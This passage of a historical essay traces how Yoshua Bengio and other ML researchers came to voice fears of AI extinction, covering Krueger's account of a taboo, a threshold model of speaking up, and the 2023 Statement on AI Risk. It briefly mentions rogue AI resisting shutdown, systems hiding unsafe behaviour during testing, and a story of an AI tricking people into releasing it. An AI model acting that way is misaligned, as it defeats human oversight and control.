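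Whether this reply works depends on how quickly people can detect an outbreak and produce a vaccine, which biosecurity specialists can judge better than ML researchers.

Bengio's proposed ban on powerful autonomous systems also makes defense harder. As the forum reader had suggested, defenders will be at a disadvantage if law-abiding developers obey the ban and a criminal group does not. Bengio proposed building powerful systems that only answer questions and, as a last resort, having an international organization build a safe superhuman AI for protection, an option he called "tricky". It remains uncertain whether people advised by a question-answering system could respond quickly enough to an AI that acts autonomously.

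### An old argument from a new author

Most of this was familiar outside machine learning. Bengio's references include Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety. Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, published in a physics journal in 2015, had already reviewed a range of proposals for dealing with the danger. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

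Others had laid the argument out in premises before Bengio did. In a 2016 exchange on Econlib, an economics site, a skeptic examined Yudkowsky's argument one premise at a time. He thought the premise that AI would not be "automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no group of people is automatically nice either. He did accept a non-trivial chance that AI systems would be dangerous, but only because many governments would make them so on purpose, and this scared him no more than the bad governments that already existed. Bengio began with deliberate misuse, the one danger the skeptic had granted, but thought that private individuals might soon be able to do what only governments can do now.

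Bengio drew some support for his argument from his own field. He backed his claim that machines can pool experience by citing research on federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model, and on training a network across many computers. A LessWrong reader welcomed his point that rogue AI would remain a danger even after someone had learned to build safe superintelligence. The reader thought this problem was "in want of a champion", because safety researchers mostly worried that nobody could build a safe system.

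Other readers praised the presentation. One noted that the essay "avoids jargon and in-group references" and was a good length for somebody seriously interested. Another wanted some discussion of inner misalignment, in which a system trained toward the right goal ends up pursuing a different one. A third replied that more detail would make the essay less useful as an introduction. Regular readers of the forum evidently valued it as something to give to other people and did not expect to learn much from it themselves.

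The main novelty was that Bengio was the one making the argument. The Center for AI Safety introduced him to its newsletter's subscribers as "Renowned AI scientist Yoshua Bengio" and condensed his argument into three steps. Its summary left out his counter-arguments and was slightly more definite than he had been. Bengio had written that a system with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe, whereas the newsletter warned of superhuman agents with harmful goals, "which would result in a catastrophe". *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, a page of Matuschak's public notes, included Bengio and Hinton in a list meant to show that the fear was widespread among serious practitioners.

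In a comment on LessWrong, Bengio wrote that he had read a few AI safety papers over about a decade but had only recently begun writing on the subject. He was correcting a post that gave his estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50%. The figure was for superhuman AI, not existential risk, and he had got it by asking a group of reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop to raise their hands. Most of them knew little or nothing about AI safety.

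Hinton and Bengio had each heard the other's case, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion independently. Bengio thanked Hinton and Krueger for comments on a draft of the rogue AI essay, and in the *FAQ* he referred readers to Hinton's talk for the comparison of brains and computers. Both men could still be right, and each knew enough to judge that comparison for himself.

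### How Bengio changed his mind

On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. A machine learning newsletter repeated this to people in his field in an item titled *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*. That August, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio denied having said this to anyone. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities around the idea that their work did good.

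He then explained how his views had changed. Around 2015 he had dismissed such fears. In 2019 he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people might lose control of AI systems with badly chosen goals. Bengio understood the argument intellectually but kept feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". Human-level AI still seemed to him decades or centuries off. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than critical. GPT-4 seemed to him clearly better at reasoning, though he thought its makers had probably changed little except the scale and the training data.

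He also shortened his forecast because of his own research. For over two years he had been working on a way to train large networks that might give them deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, which he considered the main thing they lacked. If language was largely solved and he could see how reasoning might be, not much was left to solve before human-level AI. He now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. In the *FAQ* he had given the same range for superhuman AI, with 95% confidence, and had described his earlier estimate as 20 to 100 years. Like Hinton's dates, these are informed guesses, and the exact percentages mean little.

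TIME reported that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. His initial reaction sounds calmer in his own account. In both accounts, he changed his mind over several months, after using ChatGPT.

This does not fit the permission account of cover, in which senior figures free worried colleagues to speak. Bengio says he did not feel the danger until early 2023, and his earlier public statements are consistent with this. He does not describe having been privately worried and afraid to say so. An eminent computer scientist had put the argument to him in 2019, and it had made little difference to his work. If other ML researchers are like him, hearing the argument from Bengio may not have moved them much either, unless ChatGPT had already unsettled them.

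Bengio thought much of the resistance was psychological. Researchers want to believe that their work is good for the world, and it is painful to think it might be "greatly destructive", so they may avoid the thought or settle for reassuring arguments. He wrote that he could not dismiss the danger when he thought of his 20-month-old grandson, though on some days he wished he could. Making the topic respectable would not remove this obstacle, because researchers who no longer fear ridicule may still not want to conclude that their own projects are dangerous.

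An explanation like this shows why people might resist a conclusion, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is true. Critics could also say that warning of danger gives a famous scientist attention and a new sense of purpose. Bengio accepted that biases probably affected his own thinking, and asked people on both sides to avoid overconfidence. He objected equally to colleagues who ridiculed the danger as science fiction and to people who were certain of doom.

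Bengio also suggested a more respectable reason for silence, using a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. He concluded that scientists should not make claims they cannot support, but that decision-makers have to act before they are certain. An ML researcher trained to think like Fermi could take a 10% risk seriously and still feel that talking about it would be unprofessional.

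The following year, Bengio wrote that extreme risks from AI were "not being systematically ridiculed anymore", but that people still did not take them seriously enough. He did not credit anyone for the change. Some people had still asked him to stop talking about catastrophe, but their reason was that it drew attention away from present harms, not that the subject was absurd.

### His own essays and the reports he chairs

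In October 2023 a position paper with Bengio and Hinton as its first two authors warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", as the AI newsletter Obsolete reported. Their co-authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The journal *Science* published a version in 2024 as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". Researchers who wanted to mention loss of control in their own papers could now cite a leading scientific journal instead of a blog post or a philosopher's book.

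Bengio also continued to work on AI that does not act. In June 2023 he described it to Global News as an idealized scientist that would form theories and answer questions but have no goals of its own, so people would always make the moral decisions (Mannie, 2023). On LessWrong he rejected the idea that such a system would have to develop preferences about the world. He thought such preferences came from agency and rewards, and that a system could learn to explain its data without either. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit, to pursue this design.

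Bengio acknowledged in the *FAQ* that this approach has a weakness, since it would not be difficult to write a program that repeatedly asks such a system how to reach some goal and then carries out the answers. Auto-GPT had already done this with ChatGPT. A safe design therefore protects people only if everyone uses it as intended, and ensuring that is partly a political problem.

Bengio's most official work is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence commissioned by the 30 countries at the Bletchley Park summit. He led 96 experts in writing the first full edition, published in January 2025. An update that October covered models that reason step by step and reported new evidence that AI systems were difficult to monitor and control. The United States withheld its support from the second edition, which came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

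The International AI Safety Report is worded much more cautiously than Bengio's essays. It sorts the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, so a system that hides unsafe behavior during testing comes under much the same heading as one that gives unreliable answers. It says AI could advance at anything from a slow to an extremely rapid pace. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless measures if they act early and may be too late if they wait for proof. Bengio had already argued in his essays that the stakes were high enough to justify acting before the evidence was in.

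He was even blunter in interviews. He told Mannie that the average Canadian needed to be worried about the development of AGI. On a podcast in 2024, he said that building machines superior to people and with their own wants was "playing dice with humanity's future", and that it should be a crime, like human cloning.

A review for 30 governments has to describe the disagreement among experts, and its chair cannot simply overrule those who think he is wrong, so the difference need not mean that Bengio was hiding anything in the report. In an interview about the 2026 edition, he said that an international agreement was in countries' "rational interest" and compared it to the management of nuclear risks. He was speaking as an AI researcher, not as chair, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

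Other researchers can also cite the two kinds of writing to justify different claims. Those who cite the report can discuss loss of control as one recognized risk among many, in language close to mainstream technical framing. Bengio's essays more clearly support saying at work that AI might kill everyone, but they are backed only by his own authority.

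## Researchers' accounts of the taboo, and how senior speakers could weaken it

Bengio's essays would have surprised people who worked in his laboratory ten years earlier. David Krueger, whom a LessWrong commenter credited with much of Bengio's concern, came to the University of Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree. The year before, he had watched Hinton's online course on neural networks and concluded that human-level AI might be only a couple of decades away. He chose the field largely because he feared that such AI would wipe people out, and he wanted to know why the experts weren't worried. He thought they might have good reasons, or might even look forward to AI replacing humanity, but he found that most of them had not considered the question.

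### Ridicule in Montreal

Krueger kept a low profile at first. One evening over drinks, a labmate asked the group what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger said it would eat the earth, and that anything after that was hard to predict. He recalls everyone looking at him as though he were crazy, though he admits he does not remember the conversation very well.

The subject became harder to avoid in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. The press ran simplified versions of his argument, and Krueger recalls that nearly all AI researchers were annoyed by what they considered ignorant speculation. Bengio, who was one of Krueger's supervisors, played down the danger on Radio Canada. Krueger remembers him saying that such fears came from reading too much science fiction. Bengio shared the broadcast on the laboratory's mailing list and added a critical article about the first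 major open letter from the Future of Life Institute.

Krueger replied to everyone on the mailing list that he agreed more with the alarmists. He thought the institute's list of research priorities lacked urgency, probably because its authors wanted wider support, and he pointed out a passage on why an AI system with a goal might resist being shut down. He also wrote that the study of such risks was quickly becoming a reputable scientific field. Krueger wrote 21 of the thread's 66 replies, and Bengio wrote 11. In conversations around the same time, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent.

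"Taboo" describes this episode only loosely. A master's student contradicted his own supervisor in front of the whole group, the supervisor replied eleven times, and other people wrote the remaining 34 replies. Krueger later finished his graduate studies there with Bengio among his advisers, according to Mila. But he says that virtually everyone he spoke to about extinction in those years mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering. People in the laboratory could discuss the subject freely, but they risked ridicule if they took it seriously.

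Most of this depends on Krueger's memory, although he has published the text of his email. The evidence for Bengio's dismissals is better, since Bengio's own later account confirms them.

### Polite disinterest

In the blog series *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger (2026) recalls that reporters wanted to hear from Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, and that all three played down the danger. He suspects that they didn't want to ask whether their work was harmful just when it was finally succeeding. If he remembers this correctly, Hinton and Bengio had helped to keep the subject disreputable, and their 2023 warnings were partly a retraction of their own earlier dismissals.

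One senior AI researcher, Stuart Russell, had taken the other side. Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the main AI textbook, spoke about the danger on a conference panel in 2013 and published an article on it with Tegmark and the physicist Stephen Hawking the following April. Krueger hoped that this would change things, but people in his part of the field dismissed Russell as a "good old fashioned AI" researcher, someone whose methods predated machine learning. Although Russell was famous, his warning had not protected those who agreed with him, and deep learning researchers may have needed to hear it from another deep learning researcher.

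By 2016 the reception was friendlier. A leading machine learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety. Bengio had moved quickly from calling the fear nonsense to calling it a valid but less pressing concern that a few people should think about. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When strangers at conferences asked Krueger what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would tell him this was cool and describe their own research. He felt they were treating him like a cult member and changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

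When Krueger asked these strangers whether they worried that AI might destroy the world, a typical answer was "not really". They do not seem to have been hiding a fear that a famous colleague could have encouraged them to admit.

### Worry that people kept to themselves

Around 2020, safety research became popular because it had become useful. Large language models such as GPT-3 had abilities that only specialists could bring out, so alignment became a practical problem with commercial value. Students wanted to work on it, but their professors told them it was a waste of time. Krueger says he had this conversation half a dozen times at every AI conference. Within a few years, according to *Diary of a Doomer*, the whole field accepted alignment as a core technical problem. The usual attitude was that the problem was real but did not threaten humanity's existence. Krueger calls the safety research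 that entered the mainstream "sanitized" because researchers had to leave out extinction when presenting it to the rest of the field.

Krueger noticed another change in 2021, and especially in 2022, as professors and other researchers with at least as many years in the field began to tell him that they seriously feared human extinction and to ask him what to do. They were still careful about whom they told, and might drop a hint to see how the other person reacted before saying more. Krueger thought that this "aura of taboo" was slowing acceptance of the risk and had to change.

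In Krueger's account, people were silent for different reasons at different times. In 2013 his colleagues had not thought about extinction, and in 2016 they had heard of the argument but were not interested. It was not until shortly before the warnings, as he describes it, that many people believed in the danger and were cautious about admitting it. This could be another reason Russell's warning had so little effect, since in 2013 and 2014 Russell had few worried colleagues to encourage.

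Krueger's account also limits how much of the change Hinton and Bengio can have caused. The researchers who approached him in 2021 and 2022 were afraid before either man had warned of extinction, and most of them before ChatGPT came out. Krueger attributes the change to the language models of those years, which he thinks showed the entire field that the problems were real.

### How far to trust Krueger

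Krueger went further before a Canadian parliamentary committee, testifying that for most of his time in the field extinction was "a taboo topic", and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". *Diary of a Doomer* mostly describes milder penalties, mockery and embarrassment. In his opening statement to the committee, Krueger named nobody who had lost a job or a grant for speaking up, and his own career is a poor example of the danger. By his account he raised extinction at every opportunity for over a decade, during which he became a professor at Cambridge and then at Montreal. Still, people can fear a penalty that is rarely imposed. The most frightened researchers would also have kept quiet, so their careers can't show whether speaking up would have harmed them.

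Krueger is an interested party. He is the founding chief executive of Evitable, which *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) describes as a nonprofit that helps society confront the risks of AI. According to *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* (Mattila), he believes that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. He also started the Statement on AI Risk and called 2023 "a watershed moment" in his testimony, so he has a leading part in the history he tells. His campaign benefits if the public believes that many experts have secretly agreed with him for years, though this doesn't make him dishonest.

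Krueger also writes quickly. He said in a LessWrong comment that he tried to write his daily blog posts in an hour or two while working full-time on Evitable. Some of his dates are wrong. He told the committee that ChatGPT came out in 2023, but OpenAI released it in November 2022, and in one post he had to correct his earlier account of when Russell began to speak out. These errors are small, but they matter here because anyone trying to work out what ended the silence needs to know which events came first.

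Krueger also gave a different explanation in *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for New Scientist on 20 April 2023, writing that the main reasons AI researchers dismissed the risk were "cultural and historical". After several waves of hype had come to nothing, most of them had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and by 2012 they had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant, and often did not know the arguments themselves. Krueger was explaining why researchers were not worried, and those who had never come across the arguments could not have been hiding their agreement with them.

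In an interview published by the podcaster Michaël Trazzi in January 2023, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, Krueger said that machine learning researchers and people concerned with existential safety failed to appreciate each other's perspectives. As an example, he described a kind of story popular on LessWrong, in which people ask an AI system one yes-or-no question a day, and the system still deduces how the outside world works and tricks everyone into letting it out. He said that many people objected to this, and that his own intuition was against it too. Some of the resistance he met may therefore have been a reasonable response to implausible stories.

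### Other people's accounts

Most of the others who have described the silence are campaigners too. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, told The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, that the extinction statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. He said even people in AI wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers". Hendrycks was well placed to know what researchers said in private, because he had been asking them to sign. But his organization had published the statement, which gave him an incentive to present it as the end of a long silence.

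Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs an advocacy group called AI Governance and Safety Canada, told Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, that the open letters signed by scientists such as Hinton and Bengio had played a huge role in changing the conversation. He said it was gratifying "to know that we weren't crazy". This is close to what the permission account predicts, but L'Allié is not an ML researcher. He was a climate campaigner and Green Party candidate until books, including one that Bostrom co-edited, persuaded him in 2015 that AI was the more important issue. He was already willing to campaign for his belief before the letters, and his remark is about how it felt to have eminent scientists agree with him.

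Other researchers had no hidden worry to reveal. Nicholas Carlini, an ML researcher, went to a dinner that OpenAI held in San Francisco to discuss GPT-2, an early language model. He represented Google and went to argue that OpenAI's caution about the model was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini wrote that GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless, but that he had been "right for the wrong reasons", because the model was too incompetent to do damage. The people who warned about what later tools might do had the better argument. Carlini had said what he thought at the dinner, and his view changed as the models improved, without anyone having to give him permission.

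Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Brownell that he had read Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark and could not find an argument in them. He regarded the open letters as "a concerted effort" to change the Overton window, the range of positions that people can voice in public without losing standing. The letters' supporters agreed that this was their purpose, but Sutton was unhappy about it. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, said that academics always crave funding, and that plentiful grants from effective altruist organizations had probably influenced some of the junior faculty moving into the field. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, and its donors fund much AI safety work. If Cho is right, some junior faculty who took up AI safety in 2023 may have been following the grants, regardless of what they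 thought of Hinton.

Neither Sutton nor Cho denied that there had been a taboo, but their remarks show that researchers could stay silent about extinction out of honest disagreement and could become interested in AI safety for reasons other than courage.

### Talk of extinction before May 2023

The subject was becoming easier to raise before Hinton left Google. In *The Overton Window widens*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Akash wrote that he sometimes talked to people who were nervous about saying that AI might overpower humanity because they feared looking strange. To reassure them, he spent about an hour collecting statements by well-known people. His list included articles in the New York Times, TIME and Vox, remarks by Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, and warnings from the leaders of AI companies, one of whom had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat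 to the continued existence of humanity".

The post was online by 25 March 2023, when a comment elsewhere on the forum linked to it. That was four days before news of the pause letter and more than five weeks before Hinton's departure. Akash was trying to make nervous people feel safer speaking up, and he did so without mentioning Hinton or Bengio. His list is also hard to reconcile with Hendrycks's description of leaders who had only spoken in private, because several heads of AI companies had been saying such things openly.

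Some of these statements gave little cover. Gates said AI systems might run out of control, but added that the problem was "no more urgent today" than it had been a few months earlier. A reader who had co-written one of the articles on the list replied that Hawking, Bostrom and Musk had been speaking out for nearly a decade without changing the common understanding. Another reader, who was writing a book that he had hoped would "throw a brick through the overton window", found that the window had already moved.

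Krueger's article in New Scientist came out eleven days before Hinton's news. It began with the White House press secretary, who could not help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that everyone on Earth might die because of AI. Krueger answered that the worry was not crazy. A working ML professor could evidently publish this view in a popular science magazine that spring, even while the White House treated the question as a joke.

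### How a few speakers can end a silence

The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent their opinions because they expect others to punish them for honesty. This can make a department where half the staff privately fear extinction look exactly like one where nobody does, and each worried person may take the others' silence as proof of being alone. Hendrycks was complaining about this kind of misunderstanding. Kuran applied the idea to the communist governments of Eastern Europe, which looked secure until people began to protest in 1989, and then fell within months.

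In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of how such changes spread. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will join in. His best-known example was a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts a riot, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would riot, although the two crowds are almost identical.

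The same reasoning applies to speech. Suppose that eight junior researchers all privately think AI might kill everyone. They will say so only once 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 other people have done so. Nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody starts, and they could all remain silent for years. Then two senior researchers speak:

| People who have already spoken | Thresholds of the juniors who speak next |
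|---|---|
| 2 (the seniors) | 2 and 2 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 6 | 5 and 6 |
| 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 |

All eight juniors now talk about extinction, but none has changed their mind, so a survey of their beliefs would have given the same result before and after.

If the two lowest thresholds were 3 instead of 2, the two seniors would speak as before, but nobody would follow, because every junior would be waiting for at least three people. The warning would seem to have failed completely, even though the juniors were almost as willing to speak as in the original version. If a third person then spoke, all eight juniors would follow, and observers would probably credit the third speaker with the whole change. By the same logic, Russell's warning could have mattered more than it seemed to at the time.

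Honest disagreement can also stop the process. Suppose the thresholds are the original ones, but the juniors with thresholds of 3 and 4 are not worried and so will never warn of extinction, however many others do. The seniors speak and the two juniors with thresholds of 2 join them, which makes four speakers. The next worried junior will not speak until five others have, so four people who share the fear go on hiding it.

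The model also makes it clear why it is so hard to separate the effect of the two men from that of ChatGPT. If *s* seniors and *n* juniors have spoken, a junior with threshold *t* speaks when

*n* + *s* ≥ *t*, or equivalently *n* ≥ *t* − *s*

Two seniors speaking therefore has the same effect on the juniors as lowering every threshold by two. If Hinton and Bengio had said nothing, but a few months with ChatGPT had made extinction sound less like science fiction and lowered the thresholds to 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, two juniors would have spoken unprompted and the other six would have followed. An observer counting at the end would find eight juniors speaking in both cases.

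The main limitation of accounts like Krueger's and L'Allié's is that they are poor evidence of what ended the silence. They are more useful for showing how it felt to people who were worried, who expected ridicule, tested each other with hints and did not know how many others agreed. A researcher who began to talk about extinction in the spring of 2023 might sincerely name Hinton as the reason because he is the easiest to remember and the most respectable to cite, even if she would have spoken without him. L'Allié credited the open letters. Krueger credits language models with making researchers worried, and his own statement with increasing their interest and respect. Dated evidence would be more useful than these memories. For example, a sudden increase in slides about extinction in lecture courses in the first weeks of May would suggest that Hinton did more to end the silence than GPT-4,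 which had been out since March.

Real researchers, unlike the juniors in the example, would give some speakers more weight than others. The deep learning researchers Krueger knew seem to have given Russell no weight at all. Hinton might have counted as much with them as five ordinary colleagues, in which case he could have started the whole process by himself. Dismissals presumably count too, in the opposite direction. A student who heard Bengio blame such fears on science fiction in 2014 had good reason to wait until more people had spoken up before disagreeing with him. When he changed sides in 2023, she gained an ally and also lost a reason to stay silent. LeCun did not change sides, so students who cared most about his opinion had much less reason to speak.

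People also respond only to speakers they know about. The researchers who confided in Krueger in 2022 may not have known about one another, so their confessions may have done little to encourage anyone else. The Center for AI Safety wrote on the page for its *Statement on AI Risk* that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A published list of names can create common knowledge in a day. An organizer can also collect the signatures in private and release them together, so that nobody has to go first.

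## How the 2023 extinction statement used the two names

In his New Scientist article of 20 April 2023, Krueger asked why more experts were not "weighing in" on the danger. By 30 May, when Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published the list of signers, more than 350 researchers, engineers and executives had signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence about extinction. The center hosted the text and verified the signers by email or personal contact. Krueger told the Canadian committee that he had initiated the statement.

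The signers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the organizers first showed the text to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed. This order doesn't show whether the organizers expected Hinton's name to attract other signers or simply began with the people most likely to agree.

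### Why only 22 words

Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who were worried about powerful AI but might disagree about the specific risks or what to do about them. He did not want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because he thought it would dilute the message. The pause letter had asked for a six-month halt, so anyone who thought that was pointless or impossible had a reason not to sign.

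The statement's brevity also affected the coverage. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, told Fortune's readers that he was quoting it in full. When Hinton left Google, some reporters covered his other worries and left out extinction, but reporters could hardly leave it out when covering a single sentence that was only about extinction.

The 22-word statement was too short to include a probability, a date, a mechanism or a remedy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted similar gaps, then summarized Bengio's account of how AI systems might come to have dangerous goals, which the Center for AI Safety had covered in its newsletter. DW's readers therefore got Bengio's argument as well as his name.

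The statement was aimed at government officials as well as ML researchers. According to DW, the organizers timed it to coincide with a meeting in Sweden where American and European officials were due to discuss AI regulation. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suited these readers because governments already plan for both, and officials can do so without seeming eccentric.

### The email to Ramón Brena

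In late May 2023, Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in San Luis Potosí, Mexico, with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Dario Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic. Brena and Bengio had both signed the institute's pause letter two months earlier. Tegmark wrote that it was "essential to also mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks", and attached the "new and concise" statement from the Center for AI Safety. Brownell later described the email in her article for The Logic, a Canadian business publication.

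This email is the most direct evidence that an AI safety organization used the two names to recruit researchers. Its subject line did not mention AI or extinction, so Brena learned who he would be joining before he knew what the statement was about. The word "legitimize" suggests that Tegmark did not yet consider such debate fully respectable, even after four weeks of interviews with Hinton.

The email is less clear about whose name mattered most. Tegmark gave Amodei, who runs a company, the same prominence as the two scientists. Tegmark may have thought a company head would impress Brena just as much, or he may have wanted to show that the statement had support in both universities and industry.

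Brena considered signing the statement but declined, even though it carried Hinton's and Bengio's names. He told Brownell that something about it had seemed "off" to him. He had signed the pause letter because he worried about lost jobs and companies taking people's data without consent. He thought the idea that AI would wipe out humanity was "anthropomorphic", had little basis in science, and distracted people from present harms. He also found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19.

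Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Brownell that the institute had contacted some people in its network because the statement reflected a "shared goal" of reducing the risks of an unchecked race to build more powerful AI. This explains why the institute wanted signatures, but not why Tegmark put three famous names in the subject line. The Center for AI Safety did not respond on the record, and Hinton did not reply to her. Bengio said he was not affiliated with either organization and that signing and promoting such letters was "essential to protect democracy, society, humanity". It is unclear whether he or Hinton knew about the subject line.

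Sutton told Brownell that Bengio himself had asked him to sign the pause letter and that he had refused. Nobody asked him to sign the extinction statement, and he supposed this was because his position was already clear.

After declining, Brena learned that both nonprofits had received money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He thought the connection deserved more scrutiny. Aguirre replied that his institute had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020. Moskovitz also signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety identified him on its list as the head of Asana, a software company, and did not mention that he was a donor.

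A single email cannot show how well the approach worked. The number of people who received a similar email is not public, and those it persuaded had less reason than Brena to talk to a reporter whose article was headlined "Doom, Inc." The email does show what Tegmark hoped the names would do, and Brena's reply shows that they were not enough to persuade a researcher who disagreed with the statement itself.

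### Scientists at the top of the list

The Center for AI Safety's preface to the statement mentions common knowledge and refers to experts who "also" take the most severe risks seriously. The word "also" seems meant for readers who are already worried and think they are alone. When the organizers announced the statement, they said they hoped to move existential risk further into the Overton window. Sutton later complained that someone was trying to change what people could say, an aim the organizers had never hidden.

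Hinton and Bengio topped the list of signers from the first day, as DW reported. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Amodei came next. In a longer version of the list from the Center for AI Safety, Russell, who had warned about the danger for a decade, is 29th, and Krueger, who says he started the effort, is 72nd. The organizers evidently put fame ahead of experience with the subject, a reasonable choice if they wanted strangers to keep reading.

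They also labeled nearly every signer as either an "AI Scientist" or one of the "Other Notable Figures". Hassabis and Amodei are in the first group and Altman is in the second. This is defensible, since Hassabis and Amodei have both done AI research, but it means that four of the first five signers are labeled scientists, although three of the five run companies.

The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) begins "Top AI Scientists Warn", and its first sentence names Hinton and Bengio, with their Turing Awards, before Altman and Hassabis. A later list of notable signers puts the company heads first, followed by signers with scientific credentials. These include people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, as well as Hinton and Bengio, whom the release describes as the two most cited computer scientists.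 ML researchers would have recognized these credentials immediately, and many had probably studied from the books.

Some of the signatories' credentials are weaker than they look. The press release lists three Turing Award winners, but the third, Martin Hellman, won his for cryptography. Andrew Barto is listed as "an author" of the reinforcement learning textbook he wrote with Richard Sutton, who would have refused to sign.

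The headline was also stronger than what the signers had endorsed. They had agreed that the risk from AI should be a priority alongside nuclear war, but the headline put the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a claim about the size of the risk rather than how much attention it deserves. At least one signer came to regret this ambiguity.

By one reader's account, Jacob Steinhardt's popular essays had made no explicit claim about existential risk. Whatever he had believed before, he was now willing to sign a statement that used the word "extinction". Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did LeCun, its chief AI scientist. But the Center for AI Safety's longer list of signatories includes a research scientist at Meta AI, who evidently felt free to disagree with LeCun in public.

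At least 15 of the signers on that list, including Hinton, worked at the University of Toronto. His colleagues may have followed his example, as we would expect if signers were recruited through personal networks. But one of the 15 is Roger Grosse, who seems to have encouraged Hinton to speak out and could have recruited the others just as easily. At least five signers were from Duke University, few of them in AI and none nearly as famous as Hinton. Someone at Duke may just have forwarded the statement to colleagues.

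A record of who asked each signer, and when, would be much better evidence. If academics who had declined in early May signed once they heard that Hinton had, his name would be part of the reason. It would be a smaller part if they waited until the company heads had signed.

### Company heads in the news

The press release featured scientists, but most reporters named executives first. In the New York Times, Roose called the signers "industry leaders" and named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei before Hinton and Bengio. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) called them "industry professionals" and named Altman and Hassabis before Hinton. Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* also listed the three company heads first. Altman was the only signer named in Meyer's headline, and the photograph accompanying the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent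 AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) showed him waiting to speak at a Senate hearing.

DW mentioned only executives in its headline, although the article began its list of signers with Hinton and Bengio. AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023), written for people in scientific and technical computing, came closest to what the organizers seem to have wanted. It put "AI Researchers" in the headline and named Hinton first. The Decoder's *Existential risk* reprinted much of the press release's list of credentials and noted that LeCun was missing.

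In a look back at 2023, Gizmodo's *The experts tell us to be scared* described the signers as "Over 350 executives in the tech world" and gave Altman as an example. Roose had used a similar figure, but his included researchers and engineers. Gizmodo's description left out the scientists, so its readers would not have learned that extinction was a respectable worry among people who study AI.

Hinton's and Bengio's signatures were probably not what made the statement news, though this is based on a few articles rather than a survey of the coverage. Hinton had been warning of extinction for a month, so his signature was not surprising. It was much more surprising that the heads of three rival companies signed a statement that the technology they were building might cause human extinction.

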